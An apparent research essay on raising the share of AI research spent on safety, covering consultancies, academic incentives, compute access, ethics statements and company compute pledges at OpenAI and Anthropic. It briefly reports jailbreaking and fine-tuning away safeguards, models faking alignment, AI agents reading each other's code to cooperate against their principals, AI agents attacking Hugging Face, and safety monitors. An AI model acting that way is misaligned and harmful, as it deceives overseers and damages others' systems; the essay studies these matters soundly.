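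The study's practical test is more convincing. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight completed a three-day work trial in July and August 2025. They had to extend a method for making a language model forget dangerous knowledge so that it worked in several stages, and build this into existing test software. Three companies scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. AI agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30–40% on the same task, but those models date from mid-2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them.

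Some consultancies can do good safety engineering at short notice. Five of the eight companies that did the trial passed, but those five were about 5% of the companies approached, which is a better guide to supply. Two of the eight did the trial for free, and the others charged $45 to $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year. Large firms wanted bigger contracts, and small ones had little spare capacity.

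Almost all of the research bought this way is additional, which is a clear advantage over training. A consultant who would otherwise have built a sales forecast for a retailer wasn't going to enter AI safety. But even the best firms wanted a senior safety researcher to set the goals and direct the research. Consultancies can therefore replace some of the junior engineers that fellowships produce, but they need the same scarce supervisors as fellowships do.

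### Paying for a degree in return for service

The United States recruits some government cybersecurity staff by paying for their degrees. The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which began in the early 2000s, covers up to three years of a student's degree and adds a stipend. The graduate then has to work for a government body, usually a federal agency, for as long as the scholarship lasted. Anyone who doesn't complete the service has to repay the money.

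Graduates of MATS can work wherever they like, so taking a job in safety at least shows that they wanted it. CyberCorps graduates owe a large debt if they turn down government work, so a high placement rate mostly shows that the penalty works and that agencies are hiring. Retention rates have the same problem until the service obligation ends. Finding out whether the programme creates lasting public servants would require comparing those who stay after that with similar graduates who never held a scholarship.

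The government does get two years of work in return for two years of scholarship. An AI safety fellowship couldn't easily copy this. A service period equal to a 12-week fellowship would be too short to matter, and a much longer one might put off the strongest applicants, who have well-paid alternatives. A service requirement makes more sense for a PhD or a master's degree, where a funder pays for years of training and could lose the graduate to a capabilities team.

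A scholarship that requires graduates to work in a field also needs employers with vacancies. In 2025 a federal hiring freeze left CyberCorps graduates who were willing to serve struggling to find agencies that could take them. If they failed, they faced having to repay their scholarships. Safety funders could avoid this by arranging the jobs first, for example by funding ten posts at a research institute and then training ten people to fill them.

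## What would lead university researchers to choose safety?

A professor can move into AI safety without winning a fellowship or changing employer. She already has a salary, students and, once she has tenure (a permanent post), a nearly free choice of topic. Many of the recent safety papers with no visible link to a safety organisation probably came from universities. But a researcher considering the switch has good reasons to hesitate, because other people decide whether to publish her work, cite it and give her tenure. She also needs students who want to work on safety, and the models and compute to study it.

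### Publications and citations

The growing share of safety papers at the three large machine-learning conferences suggests that safety research has become much easier to publish. In 2023 NeurIPS gave an outstanding paper award to a broad test of the trustworthiness of GPT models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page. Researchers working on alignment training or interpretability no longer need to publish in a special venue.

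Separate conference tracks and workshops matter more for work that ordinary reviewers undervalue. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes this problem in a neighbouring field, where researchers work with outside partners for long periods and publish little. One researcher had to present early fieldwork as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance. A dedicated track can send such papers to reviewers who understand them, but hiring committees may respect it less than the main conference. Nobody seems to have measured whether these tracks attract new researchers or only collect papers that would have been written anyway.

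Safety papers also get more citations. ETO found that safety articles from 2018–2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A researcher who switches to safety won't necessarily get more citations, because different people write the two kinds of article. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most safety articles, and their work attracts attention on any subject.

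Suppose that articles from famous groups get 50 citations each and all others get 10, whatever the topic. If famous groups write 15% of AI articles and 45% of safety articles, the averages are 16 and 28. These match ETO's figures, but no researcher in this example would gain citations by switching to safety.

A few highly cited papers can also raise an average far above what a typical paper gets, and ETO's classifier sometimes mistakes other work for safety research. But safety output grew faster than the rest of AI, so its articles are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations, which biases the comparison against safety. Still, the pivot penalty suggests that newcomers will do worse than people who have worked on safety for years. A fairer test would compare safety papers with other papers by the same researchers, at the same conference and in the same year.

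### Benchmarks and competitions

A benchmark makes a problem easier to publish on, because anyone who improves the score has a result to report. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a competition called SafeBench to get more benchmarks, taking submissions for 11 months from March 2024. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, three of whom received $50,000 each and five $20,000 each. Schmidt Sciences paid for the prizes.

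The winners included good work, but the competition may not have caused it. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), the company and ETH Zurich had released their benchmark the year before the award. Cybench, which tests how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks, also won a first prize, but the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using it by then.

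The money can't have been much of an incentive either, since the prizes averaged about $2,500 per submission, less than two weeks of a MATS stipend. Recognition probably mattered more, especially to students. Stanford Law School, for example, celebrated the law student who built Cybench with a team of computer science students in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. A small role for money also fits the earlier finding that topics grew only slightly more after prizes with cash than after prizes without it.

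The SafeBench competition rewarded work on some subjects that conferences neglect. One winner tests methods for detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and another tests how well models understand biological laboratory protocols. A competition can therefore draw attention to rare topics if its judges look for them. But several winning benchmarks measure dangerous skills such as hacking, and a developer could use them to improve those skills in a model as well as to detect when they have become too strong.

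### Getting a permanent post

Safety and ethics researchers don't report career worries as a major obstacle, at least for one kind of research. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 of them about research with human participants, such as an experiment on whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal):

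| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

These ratings probably understate the problem, because everyone in the survey already worked on safety or ethics. It missed anyone whose career worries had kept them out. Time and money also affect careers indirectly. One of the 17 people whom Bo and colleagues interviewed lost a grant and couldn't run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. An assistant professor with a few years to build a publication record has a reason to choose the cheap paper, even if the expensive study would reveal more about harm.

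Students have even less freedom. One doctoral student's adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and building AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" other questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee wanted to be accepted as a theorist and feared that colleagues would dismiss studies involving people as "'woman' research".

A doctoral fellowship that belongs to the student would let her work on safety without depending on her adviser's grants. One interviewee's nonprofit already pays for student fellowships, partly because universities have the ethics boards it lacks. But the student would still need an adviser who knows the subject. There is also no good evidence yet on how many fellowship holders stay in safety.

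A new faculty post does more to draw researchers to safety, because a department that advertises for a safety researcher can't reject applicants for working on the subject. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers of AI in an otherwise bleak job market for the humanities. A philosophy student choosing a thesis topic now has a strong practical reason to consider AI. However, only some of the philosophers hired will work on safety, and a professor with tenure can later change subject.

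Universities could also change how they evaluate researchers. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) explains that AI has made impressive papers common, so academics are reconsidering how they judge one another, and some want to limit how many papers a researcher publishes. If hiring committees read a few of each candidate's papers closely instead of counting them all, researchers who do slow studies with human participants should be at less of a disadvantage. But it is too early to know whether committees will do this.

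### The pull of company salaries

A researcher who succeeds at a university may not stay there. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The pay gap is enormous at the top and much smaller, though still large, for everyone else:

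| Yearly earnings, in 2015 dollars | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 2001 | $301,000 | $595,000 |
| Top 1%, 2021 | $392,000 | $1.94 million |
| Average for men, 2011–2021 | $93,000 | $158,000 |
| Average for women, 2011–2021 | $77,000 | $113,000 |

Researchers under 40 are about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on AI and universities from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. It also cites Stanford AI Index figures showing that the share of new AI PhDs going to companies rose from about 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share going to universities fell from 42% to 20%. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that some new graduates with no professional experience are offered pay that companies used to reserve for directors and executives.

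Publishing good work makes it easier for academics to leave for industry. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Remedies that help academics publish safety papers will therefore also help companies recruit those academics.

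When researchers move to industry, the effect on the safety share depends on what they work on and how much they publish. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) recounts that Tsimerman, the mathematician whose institute Coefficient Giving is funding, announced minutes after winning his Fields Medal that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. He may do more safety research there than he could at a university. But Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry published 65% fewer papers a year. With that drop, a professor who used to publish four safety papers a year would publish 1.4, and the published safety share would fall even if she worked only on safety.

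When a professor leaves for an AI company, her university also loses the students she would have trained. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who co-wrote the prizewinning paper on GPT models, joined Meta in July 2026, according to 张's summary of reporting by The Information, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. The Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez expects that most colleagues who take leave to work at AI companies will stay there. He thinks it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students and very little equipment.

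Universities can't match the highest salaries, but they can offer independence. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), academics who stayed argue that society needs experts outside the companies to govern what the companies build. This argument will persuade some people, particularly those who already have tenure, but students with debts will be harder to persuade.

### Compute and access to models

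Gonzalez's remark suggests that money isn't the only attraction. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, another Berkeley professor, joined Google DeepMind for the data, compute and budget she needed to do safety research on the most capable models. Free compute might keep some researchers like her at universities.

The Center for AI Safety has tried this with a cluster of Nvidia A100 chips, which researchers use to train and run models. Its page lists 16 professors among the users, including nine assistant professors, who usually don't have tenure yet. Researchers used the cluster to find an automatic way to get past the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. Another group showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make Meta's Llama 2 comply with almost all harmful requests. Neither project required training a new frontier model, so academics can do important safety work with far less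 compute than a company has.

The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* doesn't allow the cluster to be used for work that improves general capabilities, including work that makes models safer only by making them more capable. Staff must approve each new project, which makes it harder to relabel capabilities work as safety than when researchers classify their own work.

Free compute can disappear, though. The cluster once had 256 chips, but the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 80, or five for each of the 16 professors if shared equally. The centre has also restricted new outside applications to people with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, so the cluster now mostly helps researchers who have already chosen safety. Following up the researchers who missed out could at least show how much the compute mattered.

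Researchers also need access to models, and the kind of access depends on the research. An academic can use a chatbot's public interface to test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but she needs the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) to study how it works inside. She can get these for open models such as Llama, but only the company can give her access to an unreleased one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models, for example through government research programmes. Subsidies would lower costs, but researchers may hesitate to publish results that embarrass a company if it can withdraw their access at any time. An agreement that guarantees access for a whole project, whatever its results, would help researchers more than a discount.

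### Making every author write about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to influence researchers with a rule instead of a reward. It required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement on its possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words. Some consisted only of "Not applicable", while the one in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper ran to 4,337 words. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, which NeurIPS allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

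Many authors didn't take the broader impact statement seriously. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper. A large majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and over three quarters of those who submitted thought it played no part in whether their paper was accepted. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small, and because anyone could respond, it may have attracted people with strong feelings.

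They were largely right about the decision, because NeurIPS had promised not to reject papers over the statement alone. Ethics advisers did examine a few of that year's more than 9,000 submissions after reviewers flagged them. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers, of which NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

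NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Checklists can make authors disclose specific facts, but they do less to make them think about harm. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) found that NeurIPS's checklist greatly increased the number of papers that reported crowd workers' pay, but not other ethics disclosures. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied checklists from EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

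The best evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed 446 papers that were submitted or published again after a reviewer flagged an ethical concern. In 217 of them, the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures, and some of those might have changed without the flag. The study couldn't count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may miss some of the strongest effects.

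Reviewers see a paper only after the authors have chosen the problem and finished most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues therefore want conferences to review ethics earlier and to make authors disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Even an early review would mostly affect how researchers carry out a project they have already chosen. Safety's share of papers at the three large conferences didn't rise between 2020 and 2021, so there is no sign that the NeurIPS statement led researchers to switch to safety, though that wasn't its stated purpose.

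### A broad invitation or a narrow one

Some researchers may stay away because they think AI safety is only about human extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that this framing excludes people who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes those who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. It reviews 383 papers and finds much work on immediate problems such as adversarial attacks and unreliable data. It argues for a definition that includes all of this work and connects AI safety with older work on making aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe.

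Others fear that a broad definition would fill the field with work that does little about severe risks. The review provides some evidence for this. Its largest category was noise and outliers, which includes methods for training a classifier on data with wrong labels. This is useful engineering, but few people who worry about catastrophe would make it a high priority. O'Brien and colleagues asked specialists about harms that would kill more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion. They warn that newcomers and funders may follow the most visible research and crowd out more valuable work.

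Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review doesn't show whether a broad definition attracts more researchers. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. They also stopped searching in November 2023, before most of the recent growth. The review does show that many people already do safety research in the broad sense, but calling them safety researchers raises safety's share of AI research without changing anyone's work. For the broad definition to increase the amount of safety research, it would have to persuade some of them to take up problems they would otherwise have ignored.

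A funder could test this cheaply by sending two versions of the same call to randomly chosen researchers, one about safety in general and one about catastrophic risk, and comparing the number and quality of the proposals. Until someone does, it seems sensible to invite a wide range of researchers and be strict about which projects to fund. An engineer who has spent years making aircraft controls reliable may have good ideas about supervising AI agents, even if she has never worried about extinction. The funder can invite her to apply without funding more of her aircraft research.

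### Stating the problem in another field's language

Levine mostly avoids the dispute by giving mathematicians problems they will recognise as mathematics. His first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. If each program cooperates only when it can prove the other will, the setup looks circular, because each program's choice seems to depend on the other's.

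A result in logic called Löb's theorem solves the problem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

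Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long the search has to be. He suggests that a mathematician start by writing two such programs and finding the shortest search that lets them cooperate. The work needs no frontier model, and other logicians already know how to judge the answer, so a mathematician would avoid most of the obstacles that a professor in another subject would face.

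The problem is also a long way from current AI systems, which don't choose their actions by searching for formal proofs. Levine points out that AI agents that can read each other's code might cooperate against the people they work for, so the same mathematics could describe a danger as well as a safeguard. He published the invitation only in September 2026, so nobody can yet tell how many mathematicians will accept it. Counting those who come back for a second problem will be more informative than counting those who solve one.

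## What share have AI companies promised, and what have they spent?

By 2019 more than two thirds of the AI researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' records worked in industry, so company budgets affect the safety share more than universities do. The best-known proposal asks companies to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. OpenAI promised one safety project a fifth of the compute it had in 2023 and reportedly gave it 1–2%. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week of July 2026. No other frontier AI company appears to have published a comparable figure.

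### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. Its 25 authors included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety and didn't expect ordinary progress to make up for this. A company can often get a more capable model by training a bigger one with more compute. But a bigger model may be better at fooling the people who check its answers, and its inner workings are harder to understand. They thought some of these problems might need breakthroughs, and that more research could help because so few people had worked on them. They also thought preparing too late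 would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons for a large increase, but not for a third in particular. The article's only justification is a brief remark that a third is comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That would be true of a company that split its spending equally between safety, capabilities and other things, such as fitting models into products. But if everything except safety went to capabilities, capabilities would get twice as much as safety. Like the targets for genome ethics and nanotechnology safety, a third is a round number that nobody derived from what the research would cost.

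Many kinds of research would count towards the target. Bengio and colleagues list work on supervising models, making them honest and robust, interpreting them, reducing their biases, and dealing with failures that so far exist only in theory or in laboratory tests. They also include tests for dangerous capabilities, methods of assessing risk, and defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats. This is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of safety. Even under a definition this wide, the target is far off, since safety and ethics together made up 12.4% of the 2025 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus.

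Bengio and colleagues don't say what belongs in an AI R&D budget, when companies should reach a third, who would check, or how to count work that serves both safety and other goals. They note that some kinds of robustness improve as models get bigger, so a company could try to count part of the cost of a bigger model as safety spending.

A third of OpenAI's reported R&D spending in the first half of 2025 would be $2.2 billion, more than four times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in the whole year. Because there are so few experienced safety researchers to hire, a company that tried to reach a third quickly would have to spend most of the money on compute or broaden what it counts as safety research.

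### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team ten months later.

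*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20%. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn this anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They said the team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior executives routinely refused the team's requests.

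One of these people also told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The differences are large, and they grow if the company buys more chips. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and that its total then doubled every year. The promise would have given the team these shares of OpenAI's total compute:

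| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", so even on the most generous reading in the table, the team's share is about 5% of OpenAI's total. Most people who heard "20%" probably imagined a fifth of the company's computing power for as long as the promise lasted.

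According to Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation, the team received around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If OpenAI's leaders had the last row of the table in mind, a team with 1–2% in its first year was on schedule. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep its promise, though no longer with the team it set up for the purpose.

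The evidence that the team was short of compute is fairly strong, although most of it comes from anonymous sources. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment. The 1–2% figure is less certain. It could be a share of chips, computing time or money, and these shares would differ a good deal for a team using old chips.

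It is also unclear why the requests failed. Five of Kahn's sources thought the problems got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the main problem was that the promise had never given the team a secure claim on any chips.

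The people who had to supply the compute also had other uses for it and faced no penalty for refusing. The team couldn't show in any given quarter that OpenAI was behind, because there was no schedule, and nobody outside could check without published figures. Former employees who might have spoken up had signed agreements that let OpenAI take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman later wrote that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

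An earlier safety promise at OpenAI had also lost its force. The company's charter said it would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely, and help that rival instead. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, wrote in his notes that he discovered Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it a veto over any merger with such a rival.

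A promise that people could check would have sounded less impressive. OpenAI could, for example, have promised the team at least 5% of the computing time it used for research each quarter, with newer chips counting for more, and published the actual share. The set-aside for genome ethics works roughly this way.

The Superalignment team did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources believed that a lack of compute had prevented more ambitious projects. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models already in development than on theories about controlling future ones. That is a defensible view, but it favours work that a company needs to do anyway before releasing a product. Altman later told The New Yorker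 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is vague enough to include a very wide range of work.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate in September 2026, a few days after Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is easier to verify than most other research inputs, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

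EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took an estimated 6% or so of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, while AI-driven R&D took about 12%. The two categories may overlap, because an AI agent can also do safety research.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of its R&D compute, and AI companies also need much of their compute to run models for customers. If R&D took half of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the total. That 3% would be fairer to compare with the 1–2% reported for OpenAI, though OpenAI's figure covers one team and Anthropic's covers all the work it classes as safety.

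Measuring by compute also understates how much safety research a company does, because safety research often needs less compute than model training. A researcher can use a few chips for a month to study how a finished model detects lies, while her colleagues use thousands to train the next model. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on researchers. If a third of the researchers work on safety and use 6% of the compute, the company spends about $1.15 billion on safety. It could truthfully report a safety share of 33% by number of researchers, 6% by compute or 11% by spending.

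One week is also a short time to measure. Suppose a large training run uses half of a company's research compute, and safety uses 6%. When the run ends and those chips go to serving customers, safety's share of research compute doubles to 12%, although nobody has done more safety research. A yearly average would remove most of this problem. An obvious place to publish that average would be Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly assessment of the company's progress towards goals that include solving the technical problems of AI safety.

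Anthropic itself decided which work to call safety. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data to monitor these measures. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for auditors to verify such reports at every frontier AI company. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to slow down.

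Even with these reservations, 6% is far below a third. To reach a third with constant research compute, Anthropic would have to multiply the safety part by 5.6 and cut everything else by 29%. If it cut nothing, safety compute would have to grow nearly eightfold, and total research compute by 41%. The second option is easier for a company to accept, but it wouldn't slow capabilities research.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a figure for monitoring. In August 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it introduced a system that watches its riskiest research. The system adds about 20% to compute use, but only for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If it covers a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring takes about 2% of the total, and if it covered everything, monitoring would take about 17%.

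A few weeks later, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* left out this qualification. It described OpenAI as running "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of the company's compute. Monitoring is also mostly a precaution rather than research. It makes the company's own work safer but may not produce knowledge that others can use, so counting it as safety research would make the share look larger without adding research.

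### Why publications are a poor substitute

Companies rarely disclose their spending, so people have tried to infer it from what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2025) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve for each company to see how its safety share had changed.

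Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling steadily at Anthropic. The fall surprised Finke because Anthropic has a reputation for caring most about safety. Finke concluded that this reputation came mostly from the company's work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and Finke doubted from the beginning that the count measured what people wanted to know.

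Such a count depends heavily on where a company publishes its safety work and what else it publishes. One reader replied that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had left out, and Finke agreed to include it in a new version. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in other sciences, which lowers safety's share of its papers even though that research has little to do with its chatbots.

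A more basic objection is that companies keep most of their research on improving language models secret. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes eight papers on safety and eight on capabilities. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the company then publishes 16 more capabilities papers, safety's share of publications falls to a quarter, although the research hasn't changed. Something like this could explain the decline in Anthropic's safety share, as Finke acknowledged. The company may have had more products to write about.

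Finke wondered whether companies might publish successful capabilities research after a delay of about six months, in which case an observer could still count it by waiting. The critic replied that frontier AI companies rarely release research that improves their best models, though many still publish commercially useful safety work. A better classifier or a larger sample of papers can't correct for research that is never published.

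Finke also suggested using preprints and weighting each paper by its number of authors. That would fix the smaller problem that a short blog post currently counts as much as a year of work by thirty people. Publications are still useful for learning which safety topics a company works on, but even one week of Anthropic's compute figures is better evidence of safety's share of its research.

### What makes a company spend more

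Customers pay for some safety research, because they notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or ignores instructions. They are less likely to pay for precautions they never see. OpenAI told customers that it wouldn't charge them for its new monitoring, so it evidently had other reasons to spend the money. The attack on Hugging Face was probably the most urgent one, because a company that sells AI agents to businesses would lose sales if its agents repeatedly broke into other people's computers.

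Investors may instead push companies to spend less on safety. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company, it removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, and Fortune (2026) reported concerns that a board with investors on it would put less emphasis on safety. The new wording doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety budget, and its monitoring came after the change. But employees asking for compute could at least quote the old wording.

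Employees have some power because they are hard to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Within two months, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive had both called for a slowdown. The letter may have encouraged them, though the attack on Hugging Face and rapid progress in AI could also explain the timing.

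Threatening to resign seems to work less well for safety researchers. At least six left OpenAI in the months around Leike's and Sutskever's departures, and the company responded by disbanding Superalignment and moving its roughly 25 members elsewhere. When a safety researcher quits, the company does less safety research but also saves her salary. Losing the people who train its most profitable models would cost it far more, so the 1,000 signatures matter more if many came from outside the safety teams.

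With public ratings, a company's safety spending could affect how easily it recruits staff and wins customers. Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, a much better comparison than a count of papers. There seems to be no evidence yet that a poor grade has led a company to change its research budget. Reputations may also change too slowly to reward companies for what they spend now. If Finke is right that Anthropic still benefits from what it published around 2023, it could cut its safety research today without soon doing much damage to its reputation. Ratings based on publications would be worse than none, because a company could improve its score by keeping more of its capabilities research secret.

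Liability gives companies a direct financial reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example, a company that bore 1% of a $10 billion expected harm had no financial reason to spend $200 million on preventing it. If courts made it bear 5%, the safety method would save it $500 million, so it would pay for the method even without a promise or campaign. Bengio and colleagues want the law to hold developers responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

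This works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. An expected harm of $10 billion could be a 10% chance of a $100 billion disaster or a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. A company worth $100 billion has just enough to pay for the first, so its expected cost under full liability is $10 billion. In the second case, bankruptcy limits its expected cost to $100 million, half the price of the safety method. Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, but no insurer can cover $10 trillion.

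Liability can even discourage research if it depends on what a company knew. A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model and releases it anyway is in more legal trouble than one that never tested for it. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by extending liability to harms that foreseeably arise from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict, so ignorance would be no defence. There is little evidence from actual cases. OpenAI faced a number of safety-related lawsuits around the time people noticed the change in its mission statement. Such lawsuits give a company a reason to make its models safer, but also to promise less in writing.

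Regulation could make safety research a condition of doing business. Bengio and colleagues propose requiring developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as aircraft manufacturers must. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, research that satisfies the regulator a month earlier is worth $1 billion to the company. The company would then fund whatever research the regulator finds convincing, so the policy's success would depend heavily on how well the regulator understands the subject.

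Some company leaders want such rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. This fits the race models, since a precaution puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to take it too.

OpenAI's own preparedness framework is the clearest example of a rule that changed a company's spending. It defines a "critical" level of hacking ability. On August 7, 2026, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached this level. According to Constantin, OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run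 on hold. The threshold wasn't the only cause, since the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed the company. But it gave OpenAI a specific reason to act on a specific date, which the promise of 20% never did. The framework applied only to OpenAI, however, and Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

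## How would a required split of computing power work?

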